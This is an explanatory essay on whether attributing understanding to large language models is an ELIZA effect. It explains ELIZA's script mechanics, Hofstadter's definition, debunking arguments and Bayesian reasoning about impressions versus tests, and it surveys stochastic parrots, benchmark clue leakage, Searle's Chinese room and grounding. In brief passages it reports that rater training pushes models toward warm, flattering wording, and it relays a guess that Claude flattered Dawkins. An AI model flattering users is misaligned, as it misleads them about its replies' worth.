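# Is attributing understanding to large language models an ELIZA effect?

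## ELIZA, language models and what the charge says

The ELIZA effect is people's tendency to read more understanding into a computer's words than is warranted. The name comes from ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in the mid-1960s. ELIZA kept up a typed conversation largely by rearranging what its user had just typed, and some users were reportedly convinced that it understood them.

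Sceptics now bring the same charge against people who think that large language models (LLMs) understand. They say that fluent text misled people in the 1960s and is misleading them again today. An LLM is a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to act as an assistant; ChatGPT and Claude run on such networks. The sceptics' critics answer that the comparison fails because LLMs show real competence and ELIZA had none. Some add that people now underestimate these systems more often than they overestimate them. Judging the comparison requires knowing in some detail how little ELIZA did, because its best replies look much cleverer than the rules behind them.

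### How ELIZA produced its replies

ELIZA was a general program for matching and rearranging text. The rules for each kind of conversation were in a separate file, called a script, which users could swap for another. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum wanted to build a platform for research into how people converse with machines, not a chatbot. The script that made ELIZA famous, DOCTOR, imitates a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects patients' statements back to them.

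Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA: A Computer Program For the Study of Natural Language Communication*, printed all of DOCTOR as an appendix, so a reader can work out by hand what the program will print. The program scans the user's sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords. Some keywords have a rank. In DOCTOR, COMPUTER has the highest rank, 50, while ALIKE has 10, MY has 2, and a keyword without a number counts as 0. The program tries the rules for the highest-ranking keyword in the sentence.

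During the same scan, the program swaps pronouns, so that MY becomes YOUR, ME becomes YOU and YOU becomes I. It also cuts the input down to the single phrase it will work on. When it reaches a comma or a full stop, it discards everything after that point if it has already found a keyword, and everything before it if it has not.

Each keyword has one or more decomposition patterns, and each pattern has a list of reassembly templates. Weizenbaum gives the example of the pattern (0 YOU 0 ME), in which 0 stands for any number of words. The pattern splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The template WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU then replaces the 3 with the third part, producing "What makes you think I hate you". He compared the procedure to that of a foreigner with a good ear who catches only a couple of words of a sentence and builds a polite question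 around the rest.

The conversation that Weizenbaum published opens with the line "Men are all alike." Two of these words are keywords, ARE with rank 0 and ALIKE with rank 10, and the program uses the entry for the higher-ranked one, ALIKE. That entry contains only a pointer to a shared list called DIT, which has a single pattern, (0), that matches any text, followed by eight templates. The program prints the first template, IN WHAT WAY. This reply does not depend on the word "men", so "Cats are all alike" would have produced the same one. If Weizenbaum had given ALIKE no rank, the program would have used ARE, which comes first in the sentence, and replied DID YOU THINK THEY MIGHT NOT BE ALL ALIKE.

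Two turns later the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." The program finds no keyword before the comma, so it deletes "Well". It then finds the keyword MY, replaces it with YOUR and notes the keyword's rank of 2. It also replaces ME with YOU, which leaves YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE. The first pattern for MY requires a word that the script tags as a family member, such as "mother" or "father". The match fails because "boyfriend" doesn't have that tag. The second pattern, (0 YOUR 0), matches any phrase that contains YOUR. Its first template is YOUR 3, where 3 stands for whatever followed YOUR, so the program prints YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE.

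Whenever MY is the top keyword, ELIZA also builds an extra sentence from one of four memory templates and stores it without showing it to the user. When the user types something with no keyword, ELIZA normally replies with one of four stock remarks, such as PLEASE GO ON or I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY. But if a counter has the right value, ELIZA prints the oldest stored sentence instead.

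Twelve turns after the line about the boyfriend, the user, who has been talking about her father, types only "Bullies." The reply begins DOES THAT HAVE ANYTHING TO DO WITH THE FACT THAT and ends with the stored words about the boyfriend who made her come here. This is the most impressive moment in the conversation, because it reads as though a therapist had connected the father, the bullying and the boyfriend. Weizenbaum wrote that the program picks the memory template at random, but Hay, in *A Certain Counting Mechanism*, found that in the recovered source code of an early version, the choice depends on a number computed from the last word of the user's sentence. If the published version worked the same way, the program chose the template for this reply using the word HERE, which ended the line about the boyfriend.

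The program's apparent interest in the user's family has an equally simple explanation. To avoid repetition, ELIZA moves to the next template in a list each time it uses that list. The pattern for MY plus a family member has four templates, and four of the user's sentences have MY as the top keyword, followed by a word for a parent. The program prints the four templates in script order: a request to hear more about the family, a question about who else in the family takes care of the user, the echo YOUR FATHER, and a question about what else comes to mind about him.

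In December 2024, Lane, Hay and colleagues got the recovered ELIZA code running on an emulated IBM 7094, the computer Weizenbaum had used. As they report in *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), the code and the published script reproduced the conversation in his transcript except at two lines, where this early version lacks a feature the script needs. The program's replies are therefore genuine output, not text Weizenbaum polished. However, he evidently wrote the user's half himself, according to the Los Angeles Times article *The very first AI chatbot was released in 1966*, so the transcript is no evidence of how a real patient would have taken the program.

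Input that doesn't fit the program's templates quickly exposes them. When Lane and colleagues typed "your spoon is too big", the program printed WHAT ABOUT YOUR OWN SPOON IS TOO BIG, and when they repeated the sentence, it printed ARE YOU WORRIED ABOUT SOMEONE ELSES SPOON IS TOO BIG. Both replies are ungrammatical because the program inserted a clause where its templates need a noun.

Weizenbaum chose the therapist's role because it hides this sort of ignorance. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that he has a purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that the speaker makes this assumption, and that whether it is realistic is "an altogether separate question". He listed concealing ELIZA's lack of understanding among the program's principal objectives up to that point. Hay compared a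 printout of March 1965 with the published script and saw a gradual improvement in this concealment.

The script contains some insight into how people talk. When the user complains that men are "always" bugging her, the program prints CAN YOU THINK OF A SPECIFIC EXAMPLE, because ALWAYS is a keyword. The rule reflects Weizenbaum's shrewd observation that people who say "always" or "everybody" usually have some particular event or person in mind. He called the script, loosely, a model of certain aspects of the world, and its quality shows how well its writer understood those aspects.

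### What the label already assumes

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defined the ELIZA effect in *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies* (1995) as people's tendency to "read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols", especially words, that computers have strung together (quoted in Dillon, 2019, *'The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers'*). In his deliberately trivial example, someone puts a deposit slip into a cash machine, sees THANK YOU on the little screen, and thinks the machine is grateful (excerpted in Harkness, 2017, *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers Review*).

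The words "than is warranted" make the ELIZA effect an error by definition. Someone who calls an attribution (a person's judgement that a system has some mental capacity) an ELIZA effect has therefore already decided that it goes beyond the evidence. He may be right, but he can't use the label to show that the attribution is mistaken. Similarly, a customer who calls a bill an overcharge has already decided what the fair price was. If the shopkeeper disputes it, the customer has to produce the price list, because repeating the word "overcharge" adds no evidence.

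Everyone accepts that a cash machine displaying "thank you" isn't grateful, because everyone knows that a programmer arranged for the words to appear after a deposit. That reason is a fact about the machine, and it would hold even if no customer had ever been fooled.

Hofstadter based his charge on an examination of what a program had been given. He was writing about AI researchers, and about commentators who repeated their claims, in particular the claim that a program had made an analogy between heat flowing through a metal bar and water flowing through a pipe. In the passages that Harkness excerpts, Hofstadter notes that for each analogy the program's makers gave it a short list of assertions, for instance that water is a liquid and that the pressure in a beaker is greater than the pressure in a vial. The program had no store of knowledge that related "water" to anything else. Hofstadter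 concludes that the terms were empty tokens in the form of English words. A reader may dispute that conclusion and ask how much a program must know about water before the word stops being empty, but Hofstadter examined the program before he applied the label "ELIZA effect".

A belief can be unwarranted and still be true, as when someone guesses the winner of a race. Hofstadter also calls the effect an illusion, which suggests that the belief is false, but the definition requires only that the belief go beyond the evidence. This difference may matter for LLMs, though it does not for ELIZA or the cash machine, where the beliefs are both unwarranted and false.

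### What is different about a language model

Nobody writes an LLM's replies, or rules for composing them. Developers start with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. They cut an enormous quantity of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the beginning of a text, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. A training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability, and repeats this across the whole body of text. For a text of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the procedure tries to make this quantity small:

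$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities the network computes with them. The sum is small when the network gives high probability to the text people wrote.

Further training turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers typically train the network on examples of good replies, then adjust it towards replies that human raters prefer and, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, towards answers that pass software checks. When a user sends a message, the system feeds the conversation to the network, picks a token according to the probabilities the network computes, adds it to the end and repeats until the reply is complete.

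ELIZA discarded each sentence after answering it, except the few it stored in memory, whereas an LLM computes every token from the whole conversation, up to a length limit. DOCTOR's author also wrote each rule for a reason he could state. The regularities an LLM uses come from its training text and feedback. Its developers did not choose them one at a time and may not know what they are. Lane and colleagues see this as a break with most of the field's history, writing that before LLMs, people were trying to model human thought and code the processes into computers.

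The claim that an LLM understands therefore can't be disproved as quickly as the same claim about ELIZA. Anyone who doubts that ELIZA grasped the link between the father and the boyfriend can open the script and find the template. Nobody can tell from reading an LLM's parameters why it gave a particular answer, although researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, have begun to trace parts of the process. The lack of an easy disproof doesn't prove that LLMs understand, because a mechanism can be both opaque and shallow.

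An LLM's manner is no more trustworthy than ELIZA's, despite the difference in mechanism. Human writing is full of phrases that signal understanding, and a network trained to continue that writing will produce them too. Raters who like a warm, attentive tone will push it further in that direction. "I see what you mean" is as weak a sign of understanding from an LLM as I SEE was from DOCTOR, although the LLM may have some understanding that DOCTOR lacked.

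### Two claims in one charge

People who bring the charge against believers in LLMs tend to conflate two thoughts. For example, Mind Matters, a news and analysis site, reprinted a July 2025 reply to someone evidently impressed by an LLM's remarks about consciousness. The writer warns this intelligent correspondent about the power of the Eliza effect. He also points out that LLMs have absorbed vast amounts of text, including thousands of science-fiction stories about conscious robots, and so can sound as if they were reflecting on consciousness, though to him it all sounds empty.

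The subject there is consciousness, but people reason the same way about understanding. The reasoning explains that the correspondent was impressed because the words were fluent and of the right kind. It also makes a separate claim, that nothing lies behind the words. The point about science fiction gives some reason for caution, since it explains how such sentences could appear without any reflection. But "It sounds empty" is a reader's impression, and the correspondent had the opposite impression.

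The charge has two parts. The *causal claim* is that surface cues (fluency, the first person, sympathetic phrasing, an echo of the user's own words) lead people to attribute a capacity to the system, and would do so whether or not the system had it. The *deficit claim* is that the system lacks that capacity. Weizenbaum considered both when he separated the patient's assumption about the psychiatrist from the question of whether it was realistic. Each claim can be true or false regardless of the other, so there are four possibilities.

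| Do surface cues cause the attribution? | Does the system lack the capacity? | What has happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | The ELIZA effect as usually meant: a DOCTOR user thinks the program follows her |
| Yes | No | A true belief with a poor reason behind it |
| No | Yes | A mistake, but from some other source |
| No | No | A true belief that owes nothing to the cues |

The third row is easy to forget. Suppose a careful engineer ignores an LLM's tone and gives it a hundred hard exam questions. It answers nearly all of them correctly, and she concludes that it understands the subject. If the questions and answers were in its training data, her conclusion may well be wrong, but the LLM's tone did not mislead her. She would need to test it on questions that were not in the training data, because guarding against the ELIZA effect would not correct this error.

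The case in the second row causes most of the trouble. Suppose a tenant describes a tangled dispute with his landlord to an LLM. The reply opens with "That sounds exhausting, and I can see why you're confused", and because of that sentence he decides that the system has grasped his problem. He skims the rest, which applies the right clause of the lease and points out a contradiction in his account of the dates. If this amounts to grasping the problem on the correct theory of understanding, whichever that is, then his belief is true, but his reason for it is bad, because a script could have printed the same opening sentence.

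Strictly by Hofstadter's definition, the tenant has fallen for the ELIZA effect, because he read more into that sentence than it warranted. But an observer who concluded from this that the LLM had not understood the dispute would be wrong. So even a sceptic who proved the causal claim for every user would show only that users' impressions are poor evidence, not that they are false. Likewise, proof that LLMs understand nothing would not settle whether cues, advertising or badly designed tests had misled people.

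The causal claim is about people, so it can be true of the tenant and false of his lawyer, who read the same reply to the end and checked the clause. The deficit claim is about the system, so it doesn't vary between the tenant and the lawyer, but it can be true of one capacity and false of another. A user may think that a program follows her argument and also that it feels sorry for her, and the program might do only one of these. Whether an attribution is an ELIZA effect therefore depends on who makes it and which capacity they attribute.

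Testing the causal claim requires varying the cues while holding the capacity fixed, or the reverse, and seeing which of the two people's attributions follow. Weizenbaum asked a similar question in 1966: how could one systematically degrade ELIZA's performance to find the thresholds at which people stop believing in it? The experiment would have been fairly clean with ELIZA, which had hardly any capacity to vary. Cues and capacity are hard to vary separately in an LLM, because the same training produces both the pleasant opening sentence and the correct reading of the lease.

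## The argument from ELIZA and the replies to it

Weizenbaum published ELIZA's details in 1966, hoping that explaining the program would end the illusion it created. His paper opens with the maxim that "to explain is to explain away". He wrote that programs can dazzle even experienced observers, but once someone explains a program's workings in plain language, the observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios.

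The maxim fails as a general rule. If every explanation explained its object away, a complete account of the brain would show that people understand nothing either. The explanation of ELIZA removed the appearance of understanding because of the particular facts it revealed. Someone who learns that the program would have printed IN WHAT WAY in reply to the same remark about cats has no reason left to think that it understood the remark about men. Sceptics about LLMs need either comparable facts about LLMs or an argument that doesn't depend on such facts.

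### From ELIZA to stochastic parrots

By 1976 Weizenbaum had less faith in explanation. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he recalled how quickly people became emotionally involved with the program, even those who had every chance to learn how it worked. In a passage that Bonard quotes in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024), he concluded that a short exposure to a fairly simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". According to *The Limits of Computation*, the book also defends a much broader thesis, that human thought does not reduce to logical functions. If true, that thesis would apply to computers whether or not they fooled anyone.

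The best-known version of the argument about LLMs is in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Bender and colleagues point out that readers work out what a text means by building a partial picture of its writer, including what the writer believes, intends and expects them to know already. Readers do this with text from a language model just as they do with a letter from a stranger. But Bender and colleagues argue that the model has no beliefs or intentions to recover, so all the meaning comes from the reader, and coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". They call a language model a *stochastic parrot*, a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data, using probabilities about how they combine, "without any reference to meaning".

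Bender and colleagues illustrate their argument with a series of questions and answers about a Russian mercenary group, written by GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. One answer gives the group's leader a long career, with dates and postings. It stays on topic and reads like an entry in a reference work. Bender and colleagues think readers take it as information because they are used to text written by someone who meant it.

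Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term *linguistic pareidolia* for a reader's perception of a human-like mind in language that resembles the products of human thought, even when the language is not sufficient evidence of one. Ordinary pareidolia is the experience of seeing, for example, a face in a cloud. Coherence, talk of "I", expressions of emotion and apparent responsiveness trigger the linguistic kind. They add that attributing a mental capacity to an AI system need not be a mistake. The comparison with clouds makes this easy to forget, because everyone already knows that clouds have no faces. A photograph of a real face triggers the same response, so viewers can't tell from the response alone which of the two they are looking at.

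Suchman (2026), in *Why Computers Still Can't Chat*, puts less weight on the reader's psychology. She has criticised claims about human-machine communication since the 1980s, and she argues that the important differences between people and machines have persisted through large changes in technique. In her view, these differences lie in people's ability to make sense of each other jointly, amid the unpredictable events of a shared world. She holds that this ability cannot be reduced to the digital input that all computation needs. If she is right, it makes no difference that ELIZA ran on a script and an LLM runs on a neural network. She says she wants to demystify how computers work and draw attention to the people and economic interests responsible for the consequences, not to diminish what computers can do.

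### The argument in steps

A debunking argument holds that a belief lacks support because its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true. The ELIZA comparison supports an argument of this kind:

1. People form the impression that a conversational system understands them largely from surface cues, such as fluency, the first person and apt references to what they have said.
2. These cues produce the impression almost as readily when the system understands nothing as when it understands.
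3. LLMs produce the same cues, and do so far better than ELIZA did.
4. If an impression would have arisen almost as readily had it been false, it is poor evidence.

It follows that the impression that an LLM understands is poor evidence that it does. This is the weak conclusion. The strong conclusion, the deficit claim, is that LLMs do not understand.

Psychological research gives fair support to the claim about surface cues (premise 1). *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which infants of 12 to 13 months watched someone talk to a box covered in brown fur, which beeped back. When the box rotated, the infants followed its "gaze", as they do with people but not with inanimate objects. In other studies, infants relied more on conversation than on an object's looks or its ability to move by itself. In the Los Angeles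 Times, Shrager, the cognitive scientist who studied ELIZA's history, makes a similar point about adults, saying that people converse automatically and that ELIZA was effective because it seemed to be conversing.

Premise 2 compares two rates, and the evidence for it covers only one of them. Reinecke and colleagues describe a virtual-reality study in which participants walked through a forest and reported any other beings they detected. The experimenters told them that the chance of meeting one was either 5% or 95%, but the forest was always empty. Participants reported more beings when there was mist, and a high expectation of meeting one had a larger effect. The study shows that people make false detections, but it couldn't measure how often they detect a being that is there. The evidence from ELIZA has the same gap. Weizenbaum reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that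 the program was not human, but he didn't say how many. His report therefore shows that a machine without understanding sometimes impresses people, but not how often.

The forest study also suggests that a user can count advertising twice as evidence of a mind. The advertising may lead her to expect a mind, and that expectation may produce an impression of one, which she then treats as new evidence.

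Few people dispute that LLMs produce plenty of the cues. Mark Marino of the University of Southern California complains in the Los Angeles Times that chatbot developers have all learned from ELIZA, but read it as a how-to manual rather than a cautionary tale. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever say that the impression ELIZA makes soon fades, while the one LLMs make lasts. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance might strengthen the ELIZA effect.

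### What an impression is worth

Some invented numbers show how little an impression may be worth. Suppose that a chatbot would impress 95% of users if it understood them and 80% if it did not. A user with no leaning either way starts with a probability of 50% that it understands. She talks to it and comes away impressed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her new probability:

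$$P(\text{understands}\mid\text{impressed})=\frac{0.95\times 0.5}{0.95\times 0.5+0.80\times 0.5}\approx 0.54$$

So the conversation should move her from 50% to about 54%, however striking it felt. Now suppose that she gives the chatbot a test that it would pass 90% of the time if it understood and 10% of the time if it did not. These numbers are also invented. If it passes, she should move from 50% to 90%:

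$$P(\text{understands}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.90\times 0.5}{0.90\times 0.5+0.10\times 0.5}=0.90$$

A chatbot that understood would be slightly more likely to impress her than to pass the test. But passing the test is much better evidence of understanding, because a chatbot without understanding would rarely pass it.

Ten users' favorable impressions are only slightly better evidence than one user's, because all ten users are responding to the same fluency and warm tone. If the impressions were independent, ten of this strength would together raise the probability that the model understands from 50% to about 85%. A failure to impress would be more informative. It would happen 5% of the time if the model understands and 20% of the time if it doesn't, so it should lower the user's probability from 50% to 20%.

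The starting point matters too. A sceptic who begins at 5% should rise only to about 6% after a good conversation, but to about 32% after a passed test. He and the user who began at 50% can therefore still disagree after the test without either reasoning badly. Passing a second, independent test of the same quality would bring him to 81% and her to 99%.

### From poor evidence to no understanding

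The four premises do not lead to the strong conclusion, because a belief held for a bad reason, like the tenant's, may still be true. Someone who discounts a worthless impression returns to her earlier estimate, which was 50% in the invented example, and needs a separate reason to go lower.

A recent exchange about the biologist Richard Dawkins shows how easily the two conclusions are confused. In May 2026 Dawkins wrote that he had given Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, the text of a novel he was writing, and had found its understanding so subtle that he declared it conscious. Gleick, in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, notes that Dawkins does not reveal what Claude wrote about the novel, and guesses that it "must have been fulsome". Flattery would explain Dawkins's delight, which should not persuade anyone else. But Gleick has not seen the reply, which may have been empty praise or a good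 reading of the book that also contained praise. Someone with no stake in the novel could find out by comparing it with Claude's reply.

Bender and colleagues base the strong conclusion on claims about models, not on readers' mistakes. They say that the reader's comprehension is an illusion if one side of the communication has no meaning. To support that condition, they use an earlier argument by Bender and Alexander Koller that a model has no access to meaning, because a language pairs forms with meanings and the model's training data contain only forms. They also cite experiments in which models stopped succeeding on language tests after researchers removed accidental clues. Neither argument depends on ELIZA, and the argument from form would be just as strong if no user had ever mistaken a chatbot for a person.

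They also wrote that the training data had never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That described GPT-3 better than it describes today's assistants, which developers also train on example conversations and on people's ratings of replies. A sceptic can answer that training on ratings rewards pleasing wording and doesn't involve sharing thoughts. The dispute is then about what a network can learn from text and feedback, and ELIZA can't help settle it because it learned from neither.

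Suchman's conclusion also depends entirely on her thesis. If mutual intelligibility requires a shared world that computation can't incorporate, then computers can't chat in her sense, whatever their users believe. The implications are less clear for a narrower capacity, such as working out which clause of a lease applies to a dispute.

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, report a 2022 survey on a premise of this sort. It asked active researchers in natural-language processing, the field that builds software for handling human language, whether they agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of 480 people, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

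The statement covered every possible text-only model, including ones nobody had built. The 49% who disagreed were therefore rejecting a possibility in principle, which no fact about gullible users could justify. Those who agreed, the other 51%, did not have to believe that any existing model understood anything. The figures date from 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and the statement does not cover the many current models that learn from images as well as text.

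### Evidence that doesn't depend on impressions

Critics can accept the weak conclusion in full and turn to other evidence. Mitchell and Krakauer note that people who credit LLMs with understanding rely partly on how good the text seems, a judgement open to the ELIZA effect, and partly on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. In some questions, the model must say whether one sentence follows from another. Answers are marked against a key, so a sympathetic tone doesn't raise the score. By 2022 Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model often equalled or beat people on such tests.

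Sceptics answer that a model can pass a test of understanding without understanding anything. BERT, an earlier Google model, scored close to humans on a test of arguments, but researchers found that words such as "not" helped to give away the right answers. When they altered the questions to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing. In the invented example, sceptics would dispute the 10% chance that a system without understanding passes. If such a system could pass 85% of the time by using clues, a pass would raise the user's confidence that the model understands from 50% to only 51%.

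This answer is a good one, but it has to be shown to hold for each test, as it was with BERT. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that *any* test given to models of this size may contain correlations too complex for people to notice, which allow near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding. They also ask whether it would still make sense to call the correlations "spurious" if they gave a system abilities equivalent to human understanding. A sceptic who thinks it would needs a theory of understanding to explain what such a system still lacks, because finding another hidden clue would not answer that question.

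Bender and Inie (2026) write in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* that even "the most flawless execution" of a task that people associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. This seems to rule out all evidence from performance, but it can also be read as a claim about what intelligence is. On that reading, critics can agree with it and still argue that flawless performance is evidence of understanding, just as a fever is evidence of an infection without being one.

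The sentence could also mean that performance is no evidence at all. If a model is equally likely to pass a test with or without understanding, it is also equally likely to fail either way, so sceptics could not cite chatbots' blunders as evidence against understanding. They also could not cite the experiments in which models failed once the clues were gone, which Bender and colleagues use to support their own view.

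Bender and Inie make a stronger case about names. They quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question. McDermott advised him to call it "G0034" and then see whether he could convince anyone that G0034 carried out some part of understanding. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, similarly complains that researchers took the variety of tasks in a popular benchmark as a stand-in for generality, which led to unsupported claims about "natural language understanding". McDermott's advice is sound, and it leaves open that the researcher might succeed. It applies equally to the name "parrot", which also needs to be justified by a demonstration.

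### Tricks that nobody can list

Bonard bases another reply on the difference between ELIZA's readable script and an LLM's opaque network. He finds it very convincing to analyse a program and list its tricks, as Weizenbaum did with ELIZA, but argues that nobody can do this with an LLM.

Some writers have argued from the models' design anyway. In 2021 Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith maintained that people can learn a language only because they already know a great deal, for instance how an object differs from a process. The transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, begins training without such knowledge, so they inferred that it lacks what genuine communication needs. Bonard grants their premises for the sake of argument but replies that a network might acquire this knowledge during training, even if people must have it before they learn a language.

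Bonard replies in the same way to the argument that a model can't communicate because its only goal is to complete text. Training might give it an intermediate goal, such as working out what a writer intends to convey, since this would help it predict what the writer puts next. Bonard doesn't claim that this happens, but the possibility is a problem for Bender and colleagues, who infer from a language model's training data that it doesn't model the world or the reader's mind. It is less of a problem for their claim that the model has no communicative intentions, because a system could infer other people's intentions without having any of its own.

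In Bonard's example of what a communicator has to work out, Adrien asks Pauline whether Joe brought beer to the party, and she answers, "He forgot his wallet." The dictionary meanings of the words don't connect wallets with beer, but Adrien assumes that her answer is relevant and concludes that there is no beer. When Bonard asked ChatGPT-3.5 what Pauline meant, it replied that Joe probably hadn't brought any. Given only the question "What did Pauline mean", DOCTOR would have found the keyword WHAT and printed WHY DO YOU ASK.

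Bonard does not conclude that ChatGPT understood Pauline, since it may have succeeded by luck or by more sophisticated tricks. But someone who refused to credit a machine with communicative abilities however well it performed might be guilty of chauvinism, an arbitrary preference for their own kind. Because everyday impressions can lead to either error, Bonard proposes to specify the mental capacities that human communication needs, identify the experiments that test for them, and adapt those experiments to AI systems.

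According to Mitchell and Krakauer, sceptics hold that the fluency of LLMs surprises people only because they have no intuition for what statistical correlations can do at such a large scale. If so, an LLM might run on more tricks than anyone could list. Bonard's point about opacity does not rule this out.

Sceptics can still argue that earlier programs seemed to understand but turned out not to, so we should start with a low probability that the next one understands. How low depends on how closely an LLM resembles those programs in the respects that made them fail. ELIZA failed because its replies ignored almost everything in a sentence except a keyword, and an LLM does not have that particular defect.

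### What each side should expect

The debunking argument would also prove too much if it were used to support the strong conclusion. People judge one another by many of the same cues. Weizenbaum observed that a speaker credits his partner with knowledge and insight to defend his sense of being understood, an impression that "even in real life may be illusory". If an unreliable impression of understanding showed that there was no understanding, nobody would understand anybody. Sceptics can fairly reply that people have other grounds for attributing understanding to one another. Everyone knows from his own case that a human being can understand, and other people have similar bodies and upbringings. These grounds don't apply to an LLM, so attributing understanding to it requires other evidence.

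Weizenbaum wrote in the same paper that the crucial test of understanding is whether the subject can "draw valid conclusions from what he is being told", not whether he can keep a conversation going. ELIZA could not pass this test because it discarded nearly everything its users typed.

Sceptics who argue from form and meaning, or from Suchman's shared world, can accept good results on tests of this kind and still deny understanding, so their case depends on whether those theories are right. Evidence could more easily count against sceptics who think that LLMs run on a great mass of tricks. These sceptics and the critics who see real competence should expect different results from most kinds of evidence, but both should expect reports of impressed users.

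| Kind of evidence | If LLMs rely on surface tricks | If LLMs have real competence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports of people convinced by chatbots | Many reports, some from educated users who know that they are talking to a program | The same |
| Surveys and experiments on users | Attributions rise with fluency and warmth, even when accuracy stays the same | Attributions may still follow fluency and warmth, but some users credit the system with less than it can do |
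| Hostile questioning | Replies soon stop fitting the questions, as ELIZA's did | Most replies go on fitting, though some contain errors |
| Tests with accidental clues removed | Scores fall towards the level of guessing | Scores fall little |
| Results that outsiders can check | Correct answers mainly where the training data held the answer or something close to it | Correct answers to new problems as well |
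| Studies of a model's internal workings | Associations between words that ignore the situation described | Internal states that track the situation, and answers that change when researchers alter those states |

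## What counts as understanding

Suppose a user asks an LLM why ice floats on water. It replies that the molecules in ice form an open lattice, so ice takes up about 9% more room than the same mass of water, and that a solid floats if a litre of it weighs less than a litre of the liquid. The reply is correct, but the explanation appears in many textbooks, so the reply may show only that the LLM has memorized it.

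The user then makes up a liquid, norvane, which does not mix with water. A litre of it weighs 850 grams, and it shrinks by 5% when it freezes. She asks whether frozen norvane floats on liquid norvane, whether it floats on water, and whether ordinary ice floats on liquid norvane. A litre of frozen norvane weighs 850/0.95, or about 895 grams, compared with about 917 for ice and 1,000 for water. Frozen norvane therefore sinks in liquid norvane but floats on water, and ice sinks in liquid norvane. Someone who had learned only that frozen things float would get the first and third questions wrong. Suppose the LLM gets all three right and gives the right reason each time.

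People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about whether the model understands why ice floats. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace the dispute over LLMs' performance to old philosophical disagreements about what language and cognition are. Anyone who attributes a user's judgment to the ELIZA effect has to take a side in those disagreements, because saying that the user credited a system with too much understanding requires some idea of how much it has.

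### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument that running a program is never enough for understanding. Havlík (2023) retells it in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*. Searle imagines himself shut in a room. He knows no Chinese, but he has a detailed manual, in a language he knows, for arranging Chinese characters. When people pass in questions in Chinese, he follows the manual to produce answers that a native speaker would take for another speaker's, but he still doesn't understand the questions or the answers. Searle argues that a computer is in the same position, because it has only syntax (rules for handling symbols by their form) and no semantics (what the symbols mean).

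If someone passes the norvane questions into the room, the man returns three correct answers without knowing that they are about a liquid. Searle would therefore say that the LLM only simulates an understanding of floating. Neither better answers nor better machines would change his mind, since he meant the argument to cover any digital computer.

An obvious reply is that the man is only part of the system. Nobody expects a single brain cell to know Chinese, so the man's ignorance may be little evidence about whether the man, the manual and the room together understand it. A defender of Searle can answer that if the man memorised the manual and left the room, the whole system would be inside his head, and he still wouldn't know which character means "ice". But this assumes that he would notice if he understood. According to Havlík, Anders Søgaard follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, an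 earlier critic of Searle, in arguing that people can understand language unconsciously. If so, the man's sincere report that he understands nothing is weaker evidence than it seems.

Havlík objects to Searle on different grounds. Searle counted face recognition, like understanding, among the specifically biological powers of the brain, which a computer could match only with great difficulty, if at all. Neural networks running on ordinary digital computers now recognise faces. Havlík takes this as evidence against Searle's whole argument, but it mainly counts against what Searle said about faces. Anyone can check whether a machine has recognised a face by seeing whether it picks out the right person. The Chinese room, though, is supposed to show that we can't tell from a machine's right answers whether it understands. Havlík concedes that no clear criterion, independent of human judgement,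 separates understanding from behaving as if one understood.

Searle also doesn't say what the manual contains. If the man can deal with any liquid that a questioner invents, the manual can hardly be a list of answers. At some point, following it must involve calculating a quantity that functions as weight per litre. Searle thinks this makes no difference, but many of his opponents think it matters more than anything else in the story.

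### Words and the world

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on form has no access to meaning, and they illustrated this with a story about an octopus. As Freire and colleagues describe it, a hyper-intelligent octopus observes the messages that two stranded people send each other, learns to predict what they will write, and then impersonates one of them. It can keep up a plausible social exchange but fails when a good answer depends on connecting words with circumstances it can't observe. For example, if the other person asked how to mend her shelter with what was lying on the beach, the octopus could draw only on old messages.

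The octopus lacks *grounding*, a connection between words and the things they are about. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of a tickle. People know what the word means because they have bodies, but an LLM can use it without ever having had the sensation. By this standard, the LLM lacks a person's understanding of why ice floats, because it has never seen ice or lifted a bucket of water.

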